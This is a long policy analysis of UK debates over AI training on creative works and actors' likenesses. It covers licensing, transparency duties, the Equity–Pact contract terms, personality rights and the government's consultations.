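In a CCIA survey of 500 people in the British AI industry, 83% said that a legal disclosure requirement would probably delay new products or features. The respondents had a reason to predict harm from a rule that would apply to their industry, and most of CCIA's members want a copyright exception.

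Copyright owners reply that AI companies can afford to pay. Worldwide, sellers of training data earned about £2.2 billion in 2024, roughly 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI that year. The Publishers' Association cites a report that puts developers' spending on licences at 0.1% of their budgets. Data is a small cost in these figures, but developers get much of it free, so the figures don't measure what it would cost to license all of it. An AI company would compare that cost with its income from British customers, and officials had little evidence about either.

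### Would an exception take money from the creative industries?

Sony Music, UK Music, the Publishers' Association and the Motion Picture Association all opposed a broad exception. They argue that it would let AI companies use work for free that they now sometimes pay for, and then sell products that compete with the originals.

The creative industries can point to a licensing market that already exists. Reports from 2024 describe about 14 major licensing deals by content companies with British parents. The four buyers were all American, so the money came into the UK from abroad. The Independent Publishers Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it. Officials agreed with the creative industries about who would gain from option 2, writing that overseas AI developers would keep most of the money that British owners lost.

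Nobody knows how much money that is, because companies rarely publish the terms. In one deal whose price became public, Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay HarperCollins authors $2,500 per book. Most of the known deals are between large companies, and it is often unclear whether freelancers get a share. A studio could lose a great deal from an exception while the actors in its films lose nothing, if their contracts give them no share of the licence fee.

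Some of the creative industries' other evidence is weak. In a survey by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99% of creators said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. But in a survey by an artists' collecting society, 22% had identified their work in training data and 63% were unsure. Most developers don't publish their training data, so creators usually can't tell whether it includes their work.

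CCIA has a better reply to the claim about lost income. Its *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) argues that an exception would affect where companies train their models much more than how many licences they buy. If an American company already trains in Virginia on a British drama without paying for it, a UK exception costs the drama's owner nothing extra.

This argument is persuasive as long as American law lets companies train without a licence. But it also weakens the case for a UK exception, because a company that can train in the US without paying gains little from being allowed to do the same in the UK. An exception would mainly help smaller British developers that cannot easily train abroad.

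This could change if more American courts rule against developers, as the Third Circuit did against Ross Intelligence. Companies would then have to license more works in the United States. A broad UK exception would become very valuable to them, because they could avoid paying by moving their training to the UK, but it would be very expensive for copyright owners. The UK Government reached much the same conclusion in its assessment, which compared a future in which licensing stays limited with one in which it expands.

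Ministers have a reasonable argument for waiting, because the value of a copyright exception to either side depends on cases that American judges have not yet decided. The argument for delaying disclosure rules is weaker, because whatever the judges decide, copyright owners would benefit from knowing what companies had copied.

### New ministers and the Dinenage letter

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and reorganised the government. In August Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, urged him to act on her committee's report, but by then it was harder to tell which minister would have to do so.

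Kendall's department had led on both AI and copyright. Under Burnham, Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, but the announcement of his role did not mention intellectual property, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. Narayan's (2026) letter to another committee chair shows that he was working from the Cabinet Office by September. Hansard's *Topical Questions* (2026) shows that Nandy's department now covers digital policy as well as culture, media and sport.

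More than 10,000 people signed Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a law making AI developers disclose the works they train on. A third department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade, replied on 27 August that it was still considering the idea. It added that the government would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. That test is hard to meet because option 1 could hurt AI companies, option 2 could hurt creators, and option 3 worried both.

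Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP and former culture minister, chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises Nandy's department. She said in ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that worries about AI extended to creators well beyond stars like Elton John and Paul McCartney. On 13 October she sent Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026). Her first question was which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright.

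Three of Dinenage's other five questions were about work that Kendall had promised in March. She asked when the consultation on digital replicas, which should have started in the summer, would begin. She also asked whether the labelling taskforce still expected to report in the autumn, and when the government would publish its review of creators' control over their work. The other two questions were how ministers were supporting collective licensing, in which one organisation sells permission on behalf of many creators, and how they would protect creators' interests in the government's AI strategy. She requested answers by 30 October.

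The actors addressed their own letter to Nandy the following month. She is an obvious choice for help with the creative industries, but she may not be able to change the rules on training alone. Narayan is responsible for AI, and the business department was answering for copyright in August, so she would probably need both to agree.

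## What would consent, transparency and payment require?

Equity complained that tech companies had taken creative work without proper consent, transparency or payment. Each would need its own system, parts of which already exist for books, music and advertising. Screen actors are harder to provide for because they usually depend on a production company to refuse a licence, find out what a developer copied, or pass on a share of the money.

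### Prior permission and opt-outs

If a developer has to ask first, it can't use the work of people who don't reply, but an opt-out lets it do so. The difference matters most for people who never hear that they have a choice.

Suppose 1,000 people each own a short film, and only 100 of them learn that an AI company wants to train on their films. Of those 100, 60 object and 40 are willing. Under an opt-out the company can use 940 films, but if it needs permission it can use only 40, even though the owners' wishes are the same in both cases.

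YouTube already uses prior permission for AI training by other companies. Since December 2024, channel owners have been able to allow such training on their videos through a setting that is off by default. The setting does not restrict Google's own training. Only the channel's owner decides, so the actors in a clip have no say.

Permission can also mean very little if it is buried in a contract. An actor who needs the job may accept a clause allowing AI training because the producer will hire somebody else if she refuses. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, tries to prevent this with model clauses for book contracts. They forbid AI uses without the author's consent and treat each permitted use as a separate right with its own payment. Under a similar clause for actors, agreeing to appear in a drama would not include agreeing to let a company train AI on it.

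### Why robots.txt fails for actors

Most websites that refuse AI training do so with robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address on the site. Two lines are enough to turn away OpenAI's training crawler, which is called GPTBot:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second line stands for the whole site. A compliant crawler reads the file first, looks for its own name and follows the instructions. But the file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it or use a different name. A site can also block crawlers outright, but its software must first recognise them.

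A site's owner has to list each crawler separately or block them all, including those that search engines use. Blocking GPTBot also does not stop Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web and gives the copies to anyone who wants them. An AI company can download those copies without visiting the original site.

The biggest weakness of robots.txt is that it applies to a website rather than to a work. If the BBC used it to disallow every crawler on its own website, the instruction would not cover a fan's upload of the police drama on YouTube or its subtitles on OpenSubtitles. Those sites have their own robots.txt files, which the BBC cannot edit.

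The wording of a notice can matter as well as its location. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiled the list of pictures that Stability AI used, for copying one of his photographs from a picture agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated copying. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because Kneschke had not shown that software could read such a notice in 2021.

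An owner can instead put a "do not train" label inside the file, so that it travels with each copy. However, many websites strip such labels from uploads, and a screen recording wouldn't have one to begin with. Fingerprinting, in which software reduces a video to a short signature and looks for matches elsewhere, is more robust. YouTube uses it to find copyrighted films in people's uploads. Developers could check their training data against a central register of signatures, but they would need a reason to do so, such as a legal duty.

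The UK Government accepted in March 2026 that existing tools do not meet every owner's needs and that some companies do not comply with them. It decided to support tools that the industry develops and to keep the case for regulation under review.

Even a perfect register would not settle which people should be able to use it. If only copyright owners could, a production company could allow training on a drama despite the lead actor's objection, but if every performer could, somebody with one line could withdraw a whole series. A compromise might let the developer use the series after cutting the objecting actor's scenes, which would take more work. None of these systems can remove a performance from a model already trained on it.

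### How much would developers have to disclose?

Phelan's parliamentary petition, which opened in April 2026, contains a useful standard for transparency. Developers would have to disclose the works they used in enough detail for creators to identify their own, enforce their rights, negotiate licences and be paid. The three main kinds of disclosure meet this standard to different degrees.

A complete list of works would come closest. The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic shows that such a list is possible for books, because authors could search a database of the titles it covered. Video is harder to list because a training set may contain millions of short clips with meaningless file names, and several may come from the same episode. But some data sets record each clip's web address and its start and end times, which would let a company fairly cheaply publish a list that an actor could search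 for her programmes by title.

The EU requires much less. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose AI models there have had to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. They must name the main public data sets and list the web domains that supplied the most material, generally the top 10% by amount of content, but they do not have to list individual works. For licensed data, they only have to say whether they have agreements with copyright owners and what type of material these cover. A developer that paid the production company for the police drama would not have to name the company or the drama, so the actors could not learn from the summary that somebody had sold their work.

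Disclosure on request would let owners ask about particular works. A production company could submit a title or short clip, and the developer would search for it and reply. Developers would not have to publish a huge list, but owners would have to contact every developer and trust the answers.

The table shows what each method might reveal about an episode of the police drama.

| Method | What the production company learns | What an actor learns | Main weakness |
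|---|---|---|---|
| List of works | That the developer used the episode | The same, by searching for the title | The developer has to identify unlabelled clips |
| EU summary | That the developer scraped a site where the episode was available | Almost nothing | It cannot show whether the developer used a particular work |
| Disclosure on request | Whether the developer found the episode in its data | The same, if performers can ask | People have to ask each company and trust its search |

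Developers told the government that they supported transparency but wanted high-level, industry-led commitments. They often regard their choice of training data as a trade secret. According to DLA Piper (2026), the House of Lords committee that examined AI and copyright wanted a detailed legal duty of transparency that included confidential disclosures to a regulator. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the committee wanted developers to go beyond the EU's high-level summaries. A regulator with the full list of training data could check a developer's answers to creators without showing the list to the developer's competitors.

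In December 2025, French senators proposed a different incentive for developers to keep records. If a copyright owner had evidence that a developer had probably used a work, the court would presume the developer had used it unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer could use good records to rebut that presumption, but would struggle without them.

### The government's reply to the petition

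Phelan's petition had passed 10,000 signatures by 12 August, which entitled it to a government response. It needed 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate, and had 10,463 at about the time ministers replied on 27 August. The petition closed on 29 October.

Ministers had not decided whether to introduce a legal duty, and left the question to the review of creator control that Liz Kendall announced in March. Officials are considering what information creators would find useful, what developers could reasonably provide, and whether disclosure would help with licensing and enforcement. They said they were consulting both groups, lawyers, technical experts, standards bodies and Parliament. Any legal duty would have to be "workable and proportionate".

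The review also covers technical standards, such as the signals websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. Kendall told the UK Parliament that the review would identify gaps and consider whether the government should fill them. But on disclosure the review is looking at "best practice", which companies can usually ignore, and those with the most to hide would probably be the least likely to follow it.

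### Three ways to pay

#### Direct deals

An owner can license a catalogue directly to a developer. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence to HarperCollins titles, with $2,500 going to the author and $2,500 to the publisher. HarperCollins asked authors before including their books, and they could refuse, so the deal provided for both consent and payment.

Film deals have been less clear about the rights of individuals. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its films and programmes. A year later TheWrap, an American entertainment news site, reported that the catalogue was too small for what the companies wanted, and that there were unresolved questions about the rights of actors and others who had worked on the films.

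Direct deals suit large owners, because a developer would rather negotiate one deal for 10,000 programmes than a separate deal for each. The government is funding a pilot of a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural works, but the first participants are public institutions. The government does not plan to intervene in the licensing market more generally. Many people in the creative industries agreed with that approach and expected owners to negotiate better licences once developers had to disclose what they used.

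#### Collective licences

A collective licence can cover people whose work is worth too little to justify a separate negotiation. The organisation that sells the licence divides the income among the owners of the work. The Swedish songwriters' society Stim began offering such a licence for AI training in September 2025.

The UK scheme for published works comes from the Copyright Licensing Agency, which already sells permission to copy from books, journals and magazines. In April 2025 it announced that it was working with ALCS, which collects money for authors, and a similar body for publishers to develop a licence for generative AI training. It hoped to launch the licence later that year. It is still unclear whether any large AI developer has bought one. In September 2026 Caroline Dinenage told ALCS that such organisations were "going to be absolutely key when establishing licensing markets",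 which suggests the UK market is at an early stage.

The scheme covers published text, so it will not pay people for acting even if it succeeds. Actors have a collecting society, BECS, which distributes money owed to them for certain uses of their recorded work, mostly abroad. It could perhaps also sell a licence for AI training, but only for rights its members had not already transferred to producers.

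#### A right that actors cannot sign away

A statutory remuneration right would entitle performers to payment, whatever they had agreed with the producer. The 1988 Act already contains one. If an actor transfers her right to control the rental of a film, she keeps a right to "equitable remuneration" for the rental. She can assign this right to a collecting society but cannot give it up in her contract.

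The rental right was worth more when people hired videos from shops, and Parliament did not write it to cover AI training. The Act lets the producer pay a single sum when the actor transfers her rights, so a producer might say that her original fee included that sum. A right designed for training would need to specify a separate payment.

It would also have to deal with training abroad. Parliament could give actors a share of any licence fee a British producer receives, which would work even if the developer trained its model in Virginia. But actors would get nothing from this if the developer took the programme without a licence.

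### Who gets what from a £60,000 licence?

The figures in this example are invented. The production company licenses all six hours of the police drama to an AI developer for £60,000. The writers' contracts give them 10% of the fee between them. The performers' share depends on which of three arrangements applies:

- **A buyout.** The actors transferred all their rights for a single payment when they made the drama, with no share of later income.
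- **A contractual share.** The actors transferred their rights but receive 15% of the programme's later income between them.
- **A statutory right.** The actors signed a buyout, but a new law gives performers 20% of any fee for AI training.

The cast divide their share in proportion to what each earned on the drama. The actor who plays the detective earned 20% of the total.

| | Buyout | Contractual share | Statutory right |
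|---|---|---|---|
| Production company | £54,000 | £45,000 | £42,000 |
| Writers | £6,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| All performers | £0 | £9,000 | £12,000 |
| The detective's part of that | £0 | £1,800 | £2,400 |

The developer pays the same amount for the same performances in every column. A developer could therefore pay a fair price for all its training material without the actors receiving any of the money.

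The contractual share also depends on the contract's wording. If the contract covers income from "all exploitation of the programme", the actors have a good argument that the licence fee counts. If it lists only repeats, overseas sales and streaming, the production company could argue that AI training is none of these and keep the £9,000.

If a contract required each actor's consent, any of them could refuse, which nobody can do under the three arrangements in the table. The actor playing the detective appears in nearly every scene, so she could ask for much more than £1,800. An actor in a minor role would have less bargaining power because the developer could easily do without him.

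The fee might also be much smaller than £60,000. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying YouTubers and other video makers between $1 and $4 a minute for unused footage. At the higher price, the whole drama would bring in:

360 minutes × $4 = $1,440

The actor playing the detective would receive about $43 under the contractual share. A finished television drama should be worth more than YouTubers' unused footage, but an actor worried about losing future roles may care more about being able to refuse than about the payment.

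### Equity's agreement with Pact

The union had a chance to write some of these terms into contracts in 2026, when it renegotiated its agreements with Pact on minimum terms for film and television actors and stunt performers. In December 2025, 7,746 members covered by these agreements could vote in a non-binding ballot on digital scanning, according to Screen Daily. About 75% voted, and more than 99% of those said they were prepared to refuse it.

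Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reports that Equity recommended the resulting offer. It raised minimum pay by 24% on the biggest films and 9% in television. If members accepted it, it would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Relaying a report in the Guardian, EconoTimes describes four rules for digital replicas:

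- Producers must pay performers when they use their replicas.
- They need the performer's permission for each project.
- They must limit access to people with a legitimate business need.
- They cannot use replicas during a strike where the use requires the performer's consent.

Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) says that contracts will no longer give producers "blanket consent". This is an improvement for an actor who agrees to a scan for one film but does not want the replica used in the sequel without permission. The strike rule still allows producers to use replicas where they do not need consent.

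Deadline also counted four AI "prongs" in the deal, according to Inquisitr, but these are probably not the same four rules. Only one prong was about protecting digital replicas, and all four rules seem to belong to it. Equity's public summary mentions safeguards to "prioritise human creativity", which may be another prong, but it does not give the detailed terms.

Equity asked for a term requiring informed consent before anyone used performances to train AI, but did not get that term. According to EconoTimes, the union told members that the offer contained no explicit protection against such use. An actor would therefore have to rely on her own contract, performers' rights or data protection law.

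The union also failed to get a guarantee that producers would delete digital replicas. A producer might need permission to use a replica in another film but could keep the file after finishing the first. Somebody could steal it, or a new owner of the company could interpret the contract differently. A detailed scan would also be attractive training material. The actor could still ask the producer to erase the replica under the UK GDPR, which bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but a contractual deadline would have been much easier to enforce.

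Fleming's claim that the AI terms are "the best AI provisions in the business" is hard to defend, at least on training, because the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had already negotiated a commercials contract in 2025 that bars the use of performers' data to train AI without consent. Other American terms are weaker. RedShark News (2026) reports that Hollywood studios agreed to notify the screenwriters' union if they license writers' work for training, which gives writers transparency but does not by itself give them a veto or a fee.

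Equity had done better in a smaller negotiation. In June it announced an agreement for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. The agreement requires prior informed consent to digitally recreate or reuse performances, and the Morning Star reports that every member who voted supported it.

The Pact ballot closed at noon on 30 November, and Equity does not appear to have announced the result by 5 December. A yes vote would leave the union without an explicit rule on training in its main screen agreements until 2030, unless the two sides reopened the terms. Even the clause Equity wanted would have bound producers, not AI companies, so it could have stopped a producer from selling a performance for training but not a developer from scraping it from YouTube.

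### Could developers license everything?

Developers object that no company could negotiate licences for the billions of works needed to train a large model. Many web pages and clips have no identifiable owner. If finding and contacting each owner cost only £5, a billion works would cost £5 billion before any licence fees.

In evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". That is probably true, since copyright covers nearly everything people have written or filmed in recent decades. But needing copyrighted works is not a reason to use them without permission.

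Existing deals show that licensing can work where a few companies control a lot of material. In 2023 Getty and the chipmaker Nvidia released an image generator trained on Getty's licensed pictures. In 2025 the American company Moonvalley released Marey, a video generator that it says it trained only on licensed footage. Licensing suits professional film and television because studios and broadcasters own large archives and keep records of them.

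These examples do not show that a developer could license the whole web, or that a model trained only on licensed work would be as good as one trained on everything. The Lionsgate deal suggests that even a film studio's catalogue can be too small for some purposes. Collective licences could cover more owners, but a collecting society can normally sell only the rights its members give it. UK law also lets an approved society license work by non-members who have not opted out. That would make licensing easier, but only by bringing back the opt-out that many creators dislike.

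For actors, the strongest part of the developers' objection is the number of permissions needed. A broadcaster with 1,000 episodes and 20 speaking parts in each might have to trace up to 20,000 contracts. Some of the actors would be dead, and others would have left the business decades ago. For new programmes, at least, a union agreement could replace most of that work with a standard share of the fee and a simple way to refuse. Broadcasters would still need to find out what each actor in their archive programmes had signed.

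## Would personality rights stop the use of performances in training?

Personality rights would probably not stop the use of performances in training unless Parliament wrote them more broadly than the letter's signatories ask. The signatories want rights only against digital replicas. A developer could comply with such a law by preventing its users from imitating an actor, while still training on her films and keeping every recording it had taken.

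### Equity's proposal

The letter lists what the rights should cover but does not explain how they would work. According to Inquisitr, Equity's fuller plan would give professional performers a property right in their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. It would also let anyone object to unauthorised replicas and to false attribution, which means presenting something as the work of a person who had no part in it.

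The actor who plays the detective might license her voice to a satnav company for two years. If the company kept using it after that, or put it in a television advert, she could sue for the fee she would have charged. A teacher whose pupils made a fake video of him has no fee to lose and wants the video gone, so the right to object would suit him better.

UK law already contains a small part of this plan. Under the 1988 Act, authors and film directors can object to false attribution. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark won a case against the Evening Standard over a spoof of his diaries, because many readers would have thought he had written it.

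Guernsey, which makes its own laws, has had image rights since 2012. They cover even a person's silhouette, but only if the person registers. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, recommends a UK right that nobody has to register or can waive, and that lasts until 70 years after death. Equity also wants protection to continue after death, though not necessarily for ever.

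When the government consulted on AI and copyright, Equity asked for image rights together with updated performers' rights and moral rights, according to the UK Government. Updating performers' rights could affect training more directly, because those rights already concern the copying of recordings. But in Equity's response to Nandy's conference speech in September 2026, Fleming asked only for personality rights to tackle "the unauthorised use of Gen-AI digital replicas" and did not mention training.

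### Are there "no protections in place"?

UK law offers some protection against all three harms that the signatories list, but the least against lost work.

A 2023 law made it a crime to share a fake intimate image of someone without consent, with a maximum sentence of two years. Making one has also been a crime since 6 February 2026. Bosher argues that this still leaves gaps, because the offences did not cover possession and the definition of "intimate" leaves out other humiliating fakes, such as a picture that removes a woman's headscarf. She also points out that online copyright infringement can bring ten years in prison.

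Political deepfakes might fall under a different offence, which covers knowingly sending false information with intent to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. In one fake recording, Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, seemed to back a protest on Armistice Day, and Khan said it almost led to serious disorder. The offence fits less well if someone fakes a speech only to win votes.

An actor who loses work to a replica might sue for passing off, a rule that judges developed to stop businesses misleading customers about whose goods they are selling. She would have to prove that she has goodwill or a reputation, that the business misled the public, and that this damaged her. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case against Talksport, which had edited a photograph of him to replace the phone he was holding with a branded radio. An advert with an AI-generated Kate Winslet would be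 a more sophisticated version of the same deception.

Rihanna won a similar case against Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her face on it, because shoppers would have thought she had approved it. The judge noted that Topshop "is not a market stall", where shoppers might expect unofficial goods. Abba had earlier failed to stop a company using their pictures on merchandise because the court found no confusion.

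Passing off therefore does little for an actor who is too obscure to have a reputation, or against a replica that viewers know is fake. Viewers of *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars*, a TV comedy in which performers wore celebrities' faces, knew they were watching imitations. A producer who cast a clone of the detective actor might escape liability by labelling it as AI-generated, although the actor would still lose the part. No court had tested passing off against a digital replica by March 2026. Reed Smith's *Rights of publicity* also considers passing off more useful against false endorsements than against synthetic performances.

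According to Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times*, performers' rights do not cover imitation, and data protection law gives no "clear-cut basis" for preventing a replica. The judge in Rihanna's case said that the UK has no general right to control one's own image, and the signatories would have been right to say the same.

### Three test cases

Suppose Parliament passed Equity's plan as it stands, and the actor who plays the detective tried to use it.

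#### A model that never imitates her

A developer trains a video generator on all six hours of the police drama. The developer blocks requests to depict real people, and the generator never produces anyone who looks or sounds like her.

She has no replica to object to, and nobody has attributed anything to her. She could argue that training was itself a use of her likeness, since the developer copied pictures of her face to make money. But a broadcaster also copies her face for profit when it moves the drama to a new streaming service. A court would need a way to distinguish these uses, and Equity's plan is about replicas. She would probably have to rely instead on performers' rights, if she still had them, or data protection law.

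This is the conduct that the letter calls theft, and the proposed right would leave it alone.

#### A recognisable clone

Suppose somebody uses an AI generator to put an actor in an advert for a payday lender. Equity designed the personality right for this case. She would not need to be famous, to show that viewers believed the advert, or to find out which recording the clone came from.

The right could also avoid the problem that defeated Getty's training claim. An advert shown to people in Leeds has an effect in the UK wherever the developer trained the model, and Parliament could write the law to cover such adverts.

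She would still need somebody to sue. The person who typed the prompt may be anonymous, and the lender may be a fraud. Some respondents to the copyright consultation said that users, not AI developers, should be liable for unauthorised replicas. Bosher wants the law to cover developers and the platforms that host replicas too. Google argues that this would discourage developers from designing creative tools. If only users were liable, the right could give her very little protection against the most malicious replicas.

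Winning would not remove her films from the generator's training data or entitle her to payment for them. Voice clones are a partial exception, because some come from a general model that somebody has trained further on recordings of one person. The signatories want to prevent replicas "being made of us", in the words of their letter on Megaphone UK, and building a model of one actor's voice is arguably making a replica. A right that covered making replicas as well as publishing them could stop this further training. It would not affect the original general model, which learned from thousands of voices.

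#### A blend of many people

A studio might ask an AI generator for a detective, a tired woman in her fifties with a dry sense of humour. The generator was trained on footage of thousands of actors, but the character does not closely resemble any of them. The studio could then cast the character in a part that one of those actors would have auditioned for.

Under the proposed right, a performer has no claim over an AI character unless someone can recognise her in it. If she thinks the character has her half-smile, the dispute will be about resemblance, as in Briony Monroe's complaint about Tilly Norwood. Parliament would have to decide whether the recognition that counts is the public's, her colleagues' or her family's.

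If personality rights covered mannerisms and movements, actors could sue more easily over a partial resemblance. The right would also be harder to limit, because hundreds of actors may share a half-smile, and actors learn from watching each other. A levy on training, or a right to a share of licence fees, would better suit a character blended from many performances, because actors wouldn't have to recognise themselves in it to be paid.

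Synthetic performances blended from many actors' work may be the biggest threat to actors who are unlikely to be cloned individually, such as extras and the voices in corporate training videos. In an Equity survey that Bosher cites, 65% of performers and 93% of audio artists thought AI threatened their employment opportunities. A right against recognisable replicas is most useful to people with recognisable faces and voices, including the most famous signatories.

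### Could the law be written to cover training?

Parliament could forbid anyone to use recordings of a performer without her consent to train a model that generates people. That would address the letter's accusation, but as with copyright, a company could train abroad, and the performer might never find out. Protecting everyone who appears in a recording would be harder still, because a clip of a London street may show 200 passers-by. Parliament could limit the rule to professional performances and apply it to foreign models sold in the UK. However, the government refused in March to apply UK copyright law to models trained abroad, so it would probably resist this too.

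One British proposal goes further than Equity's. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* describes a bill that the Labour MP Chi Onwurah planned to bring in September 2026. The bill would ban the creation of a person's "digital twin" without explicit consent, even if nobody published the twin. The ban would also cover models of a person's behaviour that companies use to target advertising. But a twin has to represent an individual, so a developer could probably still train a general video generator on the police drama. Onwurah used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a bill but seldom leads to a new law.

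Denmark and the United States have also focused on replicas. According to the UK Government, the Danish government's plan would let performers control the "making available" of digital replicas of their performances and give the general public a similar right. A developer that trains a model in private has not made a replica available to anyone. The plan was still a proposal in March 2026, and it is unclear whether Denmark's parliament has since passed it.

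The American bill is the NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress on 20 May 2026. According to London Freelance's *So what is a ‘personality right’ and how could it go wrong?*, the bill would let people authorise or refuse the use of their voice or visual likeness in a digital replica. Training on a film without producing a replica would not seem to need permission under that right. Lawmakers were still debating the bill on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, urged them to pass it, according to Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026).

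### Should campaigners link training and replicas?

The signatories have good reason to connect training with replicas. A generator can put Ian McKellen in a new scene only because it has learned how people look and move from a great deal of footage, and whoever makes the scene also needs a recording of McKellen himself. *AI human avatars* (2025) describes digital cloning as "recording and recreating" a person's likeness. If developers had needed performers' permission to use the footage, performers could have demanded limits on replicas in return.

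The recording used to make a clone does not have to be in the training data. A user can clone McKellen by uploading a clip of him to a generator whose developer licensed every film used to train it, so licensing would not prevent that clone.

A likeness right could also help performers bargain. A developer that wanted to sell an official McKellen voice would need his permission, and he could refuse unless it also paid for training on his films, even if he had signed away his performers' rights decades ago. Equity could try the same thing collectively, since its agreements with producers' associations govern 95% of recorded film and television production in the UK, according to the Morning Star. But performers could not bargain this way with a developer that blocks all replicas, because it would not need to license anyone's likeness.

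Bosher argues that personality rights will be effective only if AI companies disclose their training data. Disclosure would matter most when a resemblance is in doubt. If Monroe could prove that a generator had trained on her films, she could better rebut a claim that the resemblance was a coincidence.

The case for separating the complaints is that they need different remedies. According to SCL, the House of Lords committee that examined AI and copyright blamed the training problem on unlicensed use and secrecy, and the imitation problem on the lack of a personality right. In the government's consultation, most respondents to a question about replicas thought its plans for training and transparency would not give individuals enough control over their image and voice. A new law on replicas would likewise do little about training.

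Performers also have different allies on training than on likeness. Pact warned the government against new legislation on replicas and asked for robust transparency about training. The Motion Picture Association opposed a broad copyright exception for AI, but warned that even a narrow replica law could discourage storytelling and parody. Producers could therefore support actors against AI companies on training but oppose the actors on likeness.

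Ministers could grant the letter's request for personality rights in full without changing the rules on training. Campaigners can reasonably pursue both personality rights and new training rules, as long as they ask for both.

### Parody, news and signing the right away

A right to refuse any imitation would give powerful people a new way to silence their critics. A prime minister could object to a satirical video, or a film star to an unflattering biopic. The letter asks for protection against "unauthorised and malicious" replicas, but a politician may well consider all satire malicious. A broadcaster might also need to play a fake recording to explain that it is fake.

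Exceptions can deal with most of this. Bosher suggests allowing criticism, review, quotation and news reporting, and thinks the UK could follow Denmark on satire and parody. The Danish proposal protects both unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Courts would still have to decide difficult cases, such as a convincing joke that viewers share without its label.

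Contracts pose a different problem. If an actor can sell her likeness, a producer can make the sale a condition of hiring her, just as producers already ask for her performers' rights. In the consultation, some performers wanted a right that nobody could transfer, while organisations that represent them commercially often wanted one that performers could assign. Those organisations have a point, since a company investing in an authorised replica will want to be sure it can use the replica.

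The American bill would bar people from assigning the right during their lifetimes. That would prevent an outright sale, but an actor could lose almost as much through a licence for "all uses, in all media, for ever". Equity's idea of licences limited to agreed uses and periods would help only if the law made those limits compulsory. Bosher also suggests that performers should be entitled to payment whenever they transfer rights, because the market will not protect those with so little bargaining power.

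### The government's reply

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport responded to the letter by promising to consider how to protect people's control of their image without holding back legitimate innovation, according to Inquisitr. Whether Nandy also sent the signatories a personal reply is unclear. The reported response did not address the accusation about training.

The government has been more willing to change the law on replicas than on training. It agreed with the Lords committee that the law on imitations is outdated, according to SCL. Its planned consultation will explore a range of options, including a "digital replica or personality right", as quoted by Wiggin.

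Ministers had planned to start that consultation in summer 2026. The department now says it will begin before the end of the year, but it does not appear to have opened by 5 December. The government's last consultation on AI and copyright took 15 months from launch to final report. At that pace, a consultation opened this month would produce a report in March 2028, and Parliament would still have to pass a law.
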